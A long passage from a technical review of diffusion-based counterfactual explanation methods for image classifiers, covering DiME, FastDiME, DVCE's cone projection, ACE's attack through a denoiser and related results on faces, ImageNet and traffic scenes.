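Guiding the diffusion model with the classifier's gradient on the noisy image worked little better than using no guidance. A gradient computed on the original photograph is clean but does not reflect the changes already made. Stopping early barely affected how often the classifier's prediction flipped, but it left many images close to the boundary between the classes.

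### DiME's results on faces

Jeanneret and colleagues compared DiME with DiVE, an earlier method that uses a variational autoencoder. With its published settings, DiVE flipped only 44.6% of the smile labels, so the team also ran it for 100 optimisation steps. The table compares DiME with this longer run. "Same person" is the share of edits that a face-recognition network matched to the original face.

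| Measure | DiME, smile | DiVE, smile | DiME, age | DiVE, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 97.6% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| FID | 3.17 | 36.8 | 4.15 | 39.9 |
| Same person | 98.3% | 73.4% | 95.3% | 52.2% |
| Attributes changed | 3.72 | 4.63 | 3.13 | 4.27 |

The large gap in FID is partly because DiVE compresses the whole face and rebuilds it, which loses detail everywhere, whereas DiME adds only moderate noise and keeps the coarse structure. With its published settings, DiVE preserved identity better than in the table, scoring 97.3% for smiles and 98.2% for age, but it flipped far fewer smile labels.

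DiME's results also varied more from run to run than DiVE's, because each run draws different noise. The average LPIPS distance between five explanations of the same face was 0.213 for DiME and 0.044 for DiVE.

The last row of the table shows how many of the 40 CelebA attributes changed between the original and the counterfactual, according to a separate network trained to recognise them. This is a common measure of how focused an edit is. Earlier work treated a lower count as better, but Jeanneret and colleagues argue that this can penalise a good explanation. When they used DiME to change the label from male to female, it added heavy make-up and lipstick, and they suspect that the classifier relies mainly on these. A method that reveals such a dependence changes more attributes than one that doesn't, so it scores worse.

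They proposed a replacement called Correlation Difference. For each attribute, it compares the correlation with the target attribute in the dataset's labels to the correlation between the changes the method makes to the two attributes. The measure sums the absolute differences, so lower is better. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, so the advantage DiME had on the simple count nearly disappears.

The new measure also has a weakness, because it uses the dataset's correlations as the correct answer. If a classifier ignores an attribute that often occurs with smiling, a faithful explanation of that classifier would score worse for leaving the attribute unchanged.

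### FastDiME

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduced FastDiME, which removes the main source of computation in DiME. FastDiME keeps the same guided steps and losses but replaces the fully denoised image with the denoised estimate. The diffusion model predicts the noise at every step anyway, so the estimate needs only a little extra arithmetic. For a run of T steps, the number of model calls grows in proportion to T instead of T².

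DiME draws one possible clean image at random, so its gradient varies erratically from step to step. FastDiME instead uses the denoised estimate, which averages over the possible clean images. In a two-dimensional toy example, averaged over 100 runs, FastDiME moved towards the target class more directly and reached it faster.

FastDiME also avoids tracing the gradient back through the denoiser. It computes the gradient at the denoised estimate and uses it as a substitute for the gradient at the noisy image. Weng and colleagues compared this with GMD, a method that does trace the gradient through the denoiser, by editing smiles in 1,000 CelebA images on one graphics card:

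| Method | Time per batch of 5 | Time for 1,000 images | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 218.8 s | 12 h 10 min | 1,600 |
| GMD | 31.4 s | 1 h 46 min | 4,200 |
| FastDiME without mask | 10.6 s | 36 min | 1,600 |
| FastDiME | 13.6 s | 46 min | 1,600 |

The full version of FastDiME uses a mask to confine the edit to part of the image, and it is about 16 times as fast as DiME. The twentyfold speed-up that Weng and colleagues report is for the version without the mask.

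For smiles, FastDiME produced slightly less realistic faces than DiME, with a split FID of 6.13 compared with 4.89. It had a higher flip rate, 99.0% compared with 97.2%, and preserved identity in 99.8% of cases. On medical images, FastDiME's results were more realistic than DiME's. For chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, its FID was 61.4, compared with 73.3 for DiME. FastDiME without the mask had an FID of 68.0, so the mask accounts for only part of the improvement. But FastDiME's edits changed the classifier's output less than DiME's did on all three medical datasets.

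In Vaeth and colleagues' experiments, using the denoised estimate restored most of the ordinary classifier's accuracy and made its gradients much steadier, but they still varied more than those of the noise-trained classifier. Averaging the gradient over many steps removed most of the remaining difference. Each new average was 99% of the previous average plus 1% of the new gradient.

With this averaging, the share of generated baseball images that an ordinary classifier labelled as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%. The FID between the generated images and real pictures of baseballs fell from 155 to 19. The higher share alone could reflect an adversarial attack, since the same classifier guided the generation and labelled the images, but FID is computed with a different network.

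### Choosing the settings

Changing the starting noise level or the guidance scale trades success against realism and closeness to the original image. Jeanneret and colleagues varied the two settings separately. The distance in the table is the L1 distance between the edited and original images. The FID values are comparable only within each group of three rows, because the groups use different numbers of images.

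| DiME setting | Flip rate | FID | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at step 50 | 92.4% | 20.2 | 0.041 |
| Start at step 60 | 97.9% | 20.9 | 0.043 |
| Start at step 70 | 99.7% | 23.2 | 0.048 |
| Guidance scale 8 | 80.1% | 22.9 | 0.043 |
| Guidance scale 10 | 88.0% | 23.3 | 0.043 |
| Guidance scale 15 | 97.7% | 25.9 | 0.045 |

More starting noise lets the model change more of the face, including parts that have nothing to do with the smile. A larger guidance scale can flip the classifier's prediction on images where a smaller one fails, but it makes the results less realistic. DiME therefore tries the smallest scale first, which is enough for most images.

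Dhariwal and Nichol had found the opposite effect with a diffusion model trained without labels. Its FID improved from 33.0 to 12.0 when they raised the scale from 1 to 10. Jeanneret and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, but they note that generating a picture from pure noise is a different task from editing a photograph. Dhariwal and Nichol's other model, trained on labelled images, also got worse at the higher scale, with its FID rising from 4.59 to 9.11.

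Excessive guidance can bring back the adversarial problem. Jeanneret and colleagues explain that too strong a gradient adds noise of a kind that was absent from the diffusion model's training. The model cannot remove this noise, so it turns into visible artefacts, which may affect the classifier. Oueslati and colleagues saw this when they raised the guidance scale from 0.03 to 0.1 in a latent-diffusion version of Augustin and colleagues' method. White patches appeared on the faces, and some teeth seemed to glow. At a scale of 0.04, the flip rate was already 99.8% with a split FID of 11.7. Pushing the flip rate to 100% raised the split FID above 24.

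A larger distance weight keeps the edit closer to the original but may prevent it from reaching the target class. Augustin and colleagues tested this with Blended Diffusion, an editing method that they adapted to make counterfactuals. When they edited a photograph of a keeshond into a chow, another dog breed, raising the distance weight from 100 to 1,000 lowered the classifier's probability of "chow" from 77% to 7%. For a lynx edited into a cheetah, the probability of "cheetah" fell from 67% to 38% at a weight of 500 and then rose to 77% at 1,000. They found no setting that worked across images and classifiers, so they rescaled the classifier and distance gradients to a fixed length before combining them.

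### When the edit stays invisible

Even with the denoised estimate, Augustin and colleagues got nearly invisible edits when they guided the diffusion model with a Swin transformer, an accurate ImageNet classifier trained without adversarial examples. When they edited a ladybug towards a weevil, the picture hardly changed, but the classifier gave it a 99% probability of being a weevil. Editing a ringlet butterfly towards a monarch also made little visible difference, and the probability of the target class reached only 47%. When they repeated both edits with an adversarially robust classifier, the images clearly changed towards the target class.

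Giving the classifier the denoised estimate removes noise from its input, but the classifier is still just as sensitive to faint patterns in clean images. *DocVCE* reports that direct guidance generally produced adversarial examples on scanned documents as well, and *Back to the Feature* (2025), which explains video classifiers, describes the same problem.

DiME and FastDiME did produce visible smiles with an ordinary classifier, so the failure doesn't always occur. This may be because their diffusion model had learned only faces, which often differ in expression, whereas an ImageNet model has to cover a thousand kinds of object. But they also failed on some faces, and in one example neither method made a meaningful change when it had to remove a smile.

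Weng and colleagues attribute most such failures to the classifier. During the edit, it receives images unlike its training data, and its prediction may flip before the face has visibly changed. Once the prediction flips, the classifier no longer guides the edit. They suggest that an adversarially robust classifier would give more informative gradients, but add that this mainly helps people who want to generate images, because an explanation method has to work for any classifier, robust or not.

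## Borrowing gradients from an adversarially robust classifier

Augustin and colleagues found that guiding a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier produced almost invisible edits, while guiding it with an adversarially robust classifier produced clear changes. Their method, Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), therefore explains an ordinary classifier by following its gradient, but tilting it towards the gradient of a second, robust classifier.

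### Why robust gradients resemble class features

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) edited images without a generative model, using gradient descent on the pixels to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class. Horses gained stripes and apples took on the colour of oranges, whereas with an ordinary classifier the same method adds faint noise.

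The difference comes from training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each training image x with label y, an attack searches for the small change δ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked image.

The earlier two-dimensional example, with a mouth and a speckle pattern, shows how adversarial training changes the gradient. The classifier had weights of (1, 10), so a smiling face at (2, 0) has a score of 2. An attack that can move the point by 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 · √101, or about 5, and the label flips. If the weights were (1, 0), the same attack would only lower the score to 1.5. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weight on speckles, even though no training image contains any,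 and the remaining gradient points along the mouth dimension.

Ordinary training has no such effect. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on generative models, cites an earlier finding that one can alter an ordinary classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its accuracy.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove a general version of the point. Split the gradient g into a part that runs along the data manifold and a part g_off at right angles to it. Tiny random noise of variance σ² changes the classifier's output by an average squared amount of σ²‖g‖². If the noise contains only off-manifold directions, the figure is σ²‖g_off‖². The off-manifold share of the classifier's sensitivity is therefore

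‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

which is also the off-manifold share of its gradient. A classifier that barely reacts to off-manifold noise must have a gradient that runs almost along the manifold, and the reverse also holds.

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that the off-manifold part should shrink first, because a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart and can lose the rest without losing accuracy. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using several kinds of robust training. As they put more weight on robustness, off-manifold sensitivity fell first. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like a diffusion model's score at intermediate levels of robustness. The argument does not prove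 that robust training must behave this way.

Newer work is consistent with this. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* finds that the set of images a network assigns to each class has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a trained network, and finds that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose and mouth.

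However, a robust classifier can still rely on shortcuts. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the best possible classifier does not use the background, so the background does not show up in its gradient. But backgrounds that differ between the classes help to predict the label and can show up in the gradient. Santurkar and colleagues found that some robust classifiers trained only on horses and zebras relied on the background instead of the animals.

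### Sparse counterfactuals from a robust classifier

A robust classifier can produce counterfactuals without a generative model, so the edits reflect the classifier alone. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, search for the image with the highest target-class probability within a fixed distance of the original.

The result depends heavily on how the search measures distance. Boreiko and colleagues use the L1.5 distance, which raises each pixel's absolute change to the power 1.5, adds these up and takes the 1.5th root. The edits spread into the background with the L2 distance, and a few pixels took on extreme, unnatural colours with L1.

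Their solution for a linear approximation of the classifier shows why. Under a distance with exponent p, the best change to a pixel is proportional to its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1), as long as the pixel stays within its valid range. A pixel whose gradient is three times another's changes three times as much under L2 and nine times as much under L1.5. As p approaches 1, almost all of the change is in the pixels with the largest gradients.

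Eighteen machine-learning researchers compared the three distances on 94 images and could select any number of edits for each property:

| Judged to be | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Showing meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

L1.5 did better than L2 on realism and subtlety, while the small difference in meaningfulness could easily be chance.

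When Boreiko and colleagues ran the same search on an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, its confidence rose but no features of the target class appeared. The amount of robustness also mattered. On CIFAR-10, training against L2 attacks of size 0.1 was too weak to give good edits, sizes from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and size 1 produced more artefacts. Srinivas and colleagues also found that an intermediate amount of robustness worked best.

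Requiring a robust classifier is a serious limit because robustness lowers accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues used classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary version and 86.6% for a larger ordinary network. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet model reached only 45%. People who need accurate predictions will usually choose an ordinary classifier and need explanations of its predictions.

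Explaining a robust classifier in place of the original may give the wrong answer. When Augustin and colleagues edited images towards "Granny Smith", a kind of apple, using the robust ResNet-50 produced text resembling a watermark. The text did not appear with two ordinary classifiers, a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. Those two were also trained on more images, so robustness may not be the only cause of the difference.

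### How DVCE guides the diffusion model

DVCE uses the robust classifier only to adjust the ordinary classifier's gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applied a similar idea to image generation by guiding the diffusion model directly with a robust classifier.

DVCE uses a diffusion model from Dhariwal and Nichol that was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, so information about the target class has to come from the classifiers. DVCE adds noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200 and then denoises it. Starting the denoising from step 50 instead gave some edits a lower target-class probability. For a Siamese cat edited into an Egyptian cat, the probability was 76% from step 50 and 99% from step 100.

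At each step, the program computes the denoised estimate and two gradients with respect to the noisy image. The gradient c raises the target-class probability, after the adjustment described below. The gradient h increases the L1 distance between the denoised estimate and the original photograph. The program rescales both to length 1 and combines them:

g = 0.1 · c / ‖c‖ − 0.15 · h / ‖h‖

It then draws the next image:

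xₜ₋₁ = μₜ + σₜ² · ‖μₜ‖ · g + σₜ · z

This is the usual guided step, except that the factor ‖μₜ‖ scales the shift to the size of the current image.

Rescaling lets the same two weights work for every image. The gradient of a log-probability also normally shrinks as the probability approaches 100%, but rescaling keeps its length constant, so the edit can continue well past the point where the predicted label changes.

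### The cone projection

For an ordinary classifier, Augustin and colleagues replace its gradient v with an adjusted version of the robust classifier's gradient w. They imagine a cone around v that contains every direction within 30° of it. If w lies inside the cone, the program uses w unchanged. If w lies outside, the program projects it onto the cone's edge:

c = (u · w) u, where u = cos 30° · v / ‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥ / ‖w⊥‖

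Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v, and u is the unit vector on the cone's edge nearest to w.

Take v = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60° apart:

1. The part of w at right angles to v is (0, 0.866), or (0, 1) after rescaling.
2. The edge direction is u = 0.866 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0.866, 0.5).
3. The product u · w is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866.
4. The projected gradient is 0.866 · (0.866, 0.5) = (0.75, 0.433).

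A small step along c changes the explained classifier's log-probability by an amount proportional to v · c. In the example this is 0.75, so the score rises. If w is inside the cone, it is at most 30° from v and v · c is again positive. If w is outside, with an angle θ between the two gradients,

v · c = ‖v‖ · ‖w‖ · cos 30° · cos(θ − 30°)

This is positive whenever θ is below 120°. At larger angles, the formula reverses the direction and lowers the explained classifier's score, although Augustin and colleagues state that the projected gradient always raises it. The nearest point of the cone is then its tip, so an exact projection would give no classifier step. Angles this large should be rare, because two unrelated directions in a space with almost 200,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

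When the two gradients are perpendicular, with v = (1, 0) for the explained classifier and w = (0, 1) for the robust one, DVCE's projected gradient has the direction (cos 30°, sin 30°), or about (0.87, 0.5). The first example gives the same direction after rescaling, as does any angle between v and w from 30° to 120°. To a first approximation, each step raises the explained classifier's score 87% as much as a step of the same length along v.

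The noisy gradient of the ordinary classifier therefore remains the larger part of the step. Visible features may still dominate over many steps, because the noisy part changes direction between steps and partly cancels out, while the robust part keeps pointing towards similar features.

Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50°. Angles of 15° or less often produced no features of the target class, while angles of 30° or more produced them in every image shown. The researchers chose 30° to stay close to the explained classifier. Above 45°, the part borrowed from the robust classifier would have the larger coefficient.

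The borrowed gradient can also add class features by itself. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found that it did so even when the network being explained was untrained. They also found that when edits were made without the cone for ordinary classifiers, other classifiers rarely recognised the target class in them.

### Results

With the cone, the edits that had failed for the Swin transformer became visible. The ladybug became a weevil, classified as one with a probability of 99%, and the ringlet butterfly became a monarch, with 98%. Augustin and colleagues had also tried averaging the ordinary classifier's gradient over several altered copies of the image without the cone, but the edits were still nearly invisible.

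Of 48 further edits shown for three ordinary classifiers, all made with the same settings, 46 reached a target-class probability of at least 90%. Edits that turned a mosque into a stupa or a church mainly changed the roof and towers for all three classifiers. These examples were selected, so they show that the method can work but not how often.

The choice of robust classifier seemed to matter little. Augustin and colleagues combined three robust classifiers with three ordinary ones on two photographs, and changing the robust classifier altered the edits about as much as drawing different noise did. The cone projection increased the time for a batch of six edits from three minutes to five.

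The main quantitative comparison in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* tests three ways of explaining a robust ResNet-50: DVCE, the sparse counterfactuals of Boreiko and colleagues, and Blended Diffusion, an editing method adapted for counterfactuals. The ImageNet classes are divided into two groups so that unchanged images don't score well on FID. Images from each group are edited towards similar classes in the other, then compared with real images from the target group. Unedited images had an FID of 41.5. In a separate study, 20 machine-learning researchers rated 44 edits.

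| Measure | DVCE | Sparse counterfactuals | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Average target-class probability | 93.2% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| LPIPS distance from original | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Judged meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Judged subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

DVCE had the best FID and the most edits judged meaningful, but participants found Blended Diffusion's images more realistic. They could call an image realistic even if it showed nothing of the target class. For example, Blended Diffusion was supposed to turn a photograph of a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, but it left the photograph almost unchanged. Eighty percent of participants called the result realistic, and only 20% called it meaningful.

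The sparse counterfactuals changed the images least, although the researchers allowed them a distance of 150, three times what Boreiko and colleagues used for their FID scores. The larger distance raises the classifier's confidence but can add artefacts, which may have lowered the counterfactuals' realism ratings.

DVCE used no cone projection in either the FID comparison or the user study, because the classifier being explained was already robust. The results support its diffusion model and rescaled gradients, but neither evaluation tested cone projection, which non-robust classifiers need.

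DVCE also needs a robust classifier for the same kind of images, and such a classifier can be hard to train. Some edits came out blurry, and others failed because the target class was too different from the original.

### Borrowing a distance instead of a gradient

A robust network can also help without contributing to the classifier's gradient. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses one to measure how far an edited image is from the original. The method explains ordinary classifiers and searches for counterfactuals with a generative adversarial network instead of a diffusion model.

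The search begins with a path of generated images from the original to an arbitrary example of the target class. The program first shortens the path, measuring the length of each step in the features of a robust ResNet-50. It then frees the endpoint and moves it closer to the original, using the explained classifier's loss to keep it in the target class. A change that is small in pixels is not necessarily short under this distance, so a faint adversarial pattern offers little advantage.

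On photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, the method flipped 95% of labels, while four earlier methods flipped between 92% and 98%. Its FID was 8.3, against 12.7 for the best of the others. When Zaher and colleagues computed FID with a robust network, the gap widened to 9.1 against 28.3. This second measure favours a method that already optimises robust features, though the method also had the lowest ordinary FID. The starting example also affects how the result can be interpreted, because it supplies visible features of the target class before the explained classifier has influenced the edit.

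## Attacking the classifier through a denoiser

DVCE needs a robust classifier, but placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary one can achieve much of the same effect. Jeanneret and colleagues used this idea in their 2023 method, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE). ACE runs a standard adversarial attack on a photograph's pixels, but a diffusion model lightly noises and denoises each attacked image before it reaches the classifier being explained. A faint pattern that the diffusion model removes cannot change the decision, so the attack has to find changes that survive denoising.

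### How ACE makes an edit

ACE searches for the image x′ that minimises

L(x′) = ℓ(f(F(x′)), y′) + λ_d · d(x′, x)

This is the usual objective with a filter F added, which noises and then denoises the image. The weight λ_d multiplies the distance instead of the classification loss. For a CelebA face, the search runs as follows:

1. The program adds noise to the current image up to step 5 of 50.
2. The diffusion model denoises the image in five calls.
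3. The explained classifier labels the result, and the program computes the classification loss and the distance from the original photograph.
4. The program traces the gradient back through the classifier and all five denoising calls to the pixels of the image before noising.
5. Projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps, changes the pixels.
6. The program repeats these steps 50 times, with fresh noise each time.

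Projected gradient descent normally limits how much each pixel can change in total. ACE removes this limit, so only the distance term keeps the image close to the original.

The 50 steps are a shortened version of the schedule used to train the diffusion model. Each call removes more noise, which lowers the quality but makes it computationally feasible to calculate the gradient in step 4, which DiME could only approximate. ACE also uses a lower noise level than DiME, at a tenth of the schedule instead of three tenths. On CelebA-HQ and ImageNet, ACE uses 5 steps of 25.

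The search produces a "pre-explanation", which nearly always flips the label but may also change other features, such as the hair. A second stage undoes these extra changes. At each pixel, it sums the absolute differences between the pre-explanation and the original over the three colour channels, then divides by the largest sum in the image. It widens the changed areas with a 15-pixel square and keeps everything above a threshold (0.15 on CelebA) as a mask. Finally, it noises and denoises the pre-explanation again, pasting in the equally noised original outside the mask at each step, so that the finished counterfactual differs from the photograph only inside the mask.

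As in other searches, the L1 distance gave more local edits than L2. Jeanneret and colleagues gave the L1 distance a weight of 0.001, so a pixel keeps moving away from its original value only while its classification gradient is larger than 0.001.

### Why denoising removes faint patterns

The filter is almost the same as a defence against adversarial attacks. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which adds a little noise to an incoming image, denoises it and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise destroys the content that determines the label, so the best level is usually low. On CIFAR-10 they used a tenth of the noise schedule, the same share that ACE uses on CelebA.

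Noise does not affect all parts of an image equally. An image can be split into frequencies, where low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine texture. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, write the ratio of signal to noise at frequency (u, v) as

SNRₜ(u, v) = √ᾱₜ · |x₀(u, v)| / (√(1 − ᾱₜ) · |ε(u, v)|)

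where |x₀(u, v)| is the strength of the image at that frequency and |ε(u, v)| is the strength of the noise. Random noise is about equally strong at every frequency, while photographs are strongest at low ones, which is why a little noise removes only fine detail. Pei and colleagues also compared attacked images with clean ones and found that the damage from the attack grew with frequency. Most of an ordinary attack thus lies where the denoiser overwrites the image. Some of it remains at low frequencies, where attacks still shift the positions of the patterns even though they barely alter their strength.

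Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, explain the effect through the data manifold. If the data vary along some direction with variance σ², and follow a normal distribution, a small denoising step of size h multiplies any deviation in that direction by

1 − h / σ²

Directions in which real images hardly vary have a small σ², so deviations along them shrink fastest. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose the mouth has a variance of 1 and the speckle pattern a variance of 0.01. After ten steps with h = 0.005, 95% of a change to the mouth remains but only 0.1% of a change to the speckles.

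The gradient shrinks by the same factors as it passes back through the denoiser. The classifier's gradient of (1, 10), which pointed almost entirely towards speckles, becomes about (0.95, 0.01). Backpropagating the gradient through the denoiser therefore has nearly the same effect as projecting it onto the data manifold.

Liu and Wei measured this shrinkage on CIFAR-10. They took many slightly altered copies of an image and denoised them all with the same random noise. The copies' typical distance from their average fell from 1.00 to 0.24. The denoising steps cause most of this drop, since adding the noise scales all differences down by about 10% at most.

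### How reliable the filter is

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure let an ordinary network classify 70.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra training data. According to Liu and Wei, two later evaluations with stronger attacks put DiffPure's figure at about 46%.

Much of the remaining protection comes from randomness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would draw, and the defence lost most of its robustness. They conclude that the defence mainly keeps attackers from finding the best attack direction and can be weak at removing the perturbation. In Liu and Wei's version of this test, accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7%.

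These findings matter for ACE because, like such an attacker, it traces the gradient through the denoiser to find changes that remain after denoising. Nie and colleagues found that stronger perturbations need more noise to remove, and ACE does not limit perturbation size. The denoiser makes an adversarial result harder to reach but cannot rule it out.

Denoising does not restore the original image either. On CIFAR-10, Liu and Wei found that the average distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 after the attack to 3.64 after purification, because the diffusion model added new fine detail. ACE needs its second stage for the same reason.

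### Results on faces and traffic scenes

ACE improved on DiME in every measure that Jeanneret and colleagues reported for smiles on CelebA:

| Measure | DiME | ACE, L1 | ACE, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 3.17 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| Split FID | 4.89 | 3.97 | 4.56 |
| Same person | 98.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Attributes changed | 3.72 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Correlation Difference | 2.30 | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| COUT | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

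The fall in FID from 3.17 to 1.27 exaggerates the gain in realism, because ACE copies most pixels from the original. Split FID improved by only about a fifth. ACE needs about 500 calls to the diffusion model per image, compared with about 1,800 for DiME. Its explanations of the same face vary less than DiME's (an average LPIPS distance of 0.110 against 0.213), because it adds less noise and the diffusion model therefore regenerates less of the image.

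Results were more mixed on the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ. For smiles, ACE with L1 had a better split FID than DiME (20.2 against 27.7), but DiME had better COUT and Correlation Difference.

Jeanneret and colleagues also explained a classifier that decides from a street scene whether a car can drive forward or should slow down. ACE flipped 99.9% of the classifier's decisions on the BDD100k dataset, with an FID of 1.02. Some edits flipped the decision by adding traffic-light colours to buildings, which may show that the classifier responds to coloured patches wherever they appear. These edits also fit Nie and colleagues' acknowledgement that DiffPure cannot defend against changes in colour.

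Jeanneret and colleagues report a flip rate of at least 95% for ACE in their main experiments. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, reran ACE on the face dataset CelebA-HQ and got only 77.5% for smiles and 63.5% for age. They were testing a competing method and do not explain the difference, so their settings may not have suited ACE.

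Qiao and colleagues also noticed that ACE sometimes put dark patches on women's chins to make them look older. They attribute the patches to the link between beards and age in photographs of men. Their own method, CECAS, keeps ACE's attack through a denoiser but penalises changes to features it classes as spurious. Raising the penalty lowered the flip rate. They take this as a sign that many of the easier flips had used shortcuts. If so, the penalty makes the faces look more sensible by hiding part of what the classifier responds to.

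### Results on ImageNet

ACE did worse on ImageNet, where Jeanneret and colleagues used it to explain an ordinary ResNet-50 on three pairs of similar classes. They edited images of each class towards the other class in its pair. One of the classes was sorrel, a reddish-brown horse.

| Pair | Flip rate, L1 | Flip rate, L2 | COUT, L1 | COUT, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 47% | 81% | −0.45 | −0.25 |
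| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85% | 97% | 0.25 | 0.34 |

The L1 penalty probably hurt results most for zebras and sorrels because changing one into the other means recolouring the whole animal. Changing between cougars and cheetahs takes less recolouring, and many of those edits changed only the face. The negative COUT scores mean the classifier rated the original class above the target class for most of the transition, even after receiving the most heavily edited pixels.

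Jeanneret and colleagues think the classifier combines many cues on ImageNet, including the surroundings. Some edits from zebra to sorrel turned the coat brown and added a stable-like background. The low noise level may be another obstacle, since it preserves the large shapes and colours that such an edit has to replace.

### Edits fitted to one denoiser

A search through one particular denoiser may find changes that only work with that denoiser. Jeanneret and colleagues' ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a method, gives some evidence of this. They compared pre-explanations left alone, denoised with the shortened schedule used in the search, and denoised with the full schedule. The last row is the complete method, including the mask.

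| Version | Flip rate, smile | Flip rate, age | FID, smile | Split FID, smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation | 99.82% | 99.55% | 1.87 | 4.63 |
| Shortened denoising, no mask | 99.97% | 99.77% | 8.31 | 10.30 |
| Full denoising, no mask | 93.37% | 93.50% | 2.64 | 4.61 |
| Complete ACE | 99.86% | 99.35% | 1.27 | 3.97 |

Switching the same diffusion model to the full schedule raised the share of failed smile edits from 0.03% to 6.63%, but it also made the faces much more realistic. Jeanneret and colleagues expected the extra failures because the search had optimised the edits for the shortened schedule. So in about one face in fifteen, the flip depended on something that the full schedule removed.

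Judging by the flip rate alone, that could have been an adversarial pattern that got through the shortened schedule, or a weak but visible smile that the full schedule turned back into a neutral mouth. Looking at the failed edits, or testing them on other classifiers, would help tell these apart.

The 93% that survived are not necessarily meaningful either, since both schedules use the same network and may let the same patterns through. A separately trained diffusion model would be a harder test. The pre-explanations flipped almost every label without any denoising, but an ordinary classifier also responds to faint noise, and Jeanneret and colleagues saw unnatural artefacts in some of these images.

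Liu and Wei's experiments show that an attack can closely fit the random noise a denoiser uses. They optimised attacks on CIFAR-10 images against one fixed draw of the noise. The defence classified 23.7% of the images correctly when it used the same draw and 77.4% when it used a different one. Attacks made for different draws had an average correlation of 0.08. ACE draws new noise for each of its 50 updates, so it cannot tailor an edit to a single draw, but it can still tailor the edit to the schedule and the network, which stay the same throughout.

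The inpainting stage also uses a shortened schedule, and Jeanneret and colleagues chose its length to keep the flip rate high. ACE's final flip rate of 99.86% therefore does not show how many edits would survive another denoiser.

### Pruning the gradient

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* extends ACE to networks that predict a number instead of a class.

Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, changed more of the method. They argue that ACE's mask can mark the wrong region, because it depends on where the pre-explanation changed most, and that DVCE's robust classifier can obscure what the explained classifier contributes. Their method, ECED, chooses the region before the attack begins and uses no robust classifier. Like ACE and *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), it attacks through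 a denoiser. It has three stages:

1. ScoreCAM, a heatmap method, scores each part of the photograph by its importance for the original class. The program marks everything above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the region to edit.
2. Latent diffusion works on a compressed image, and decompressing it can alter the background. The program therefore adjusts the decoder and the compressed background for 500 steps, until they reproduce the original background closely.
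3. The program noises the compressed image to step 5 of 50, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, denoises it with a prompt such as "A photo of a zebra". The explained classifier labels the decoded result. The program traces the gradient back to the compressed image, sets it to zero outside the region, updates the image and repeats.

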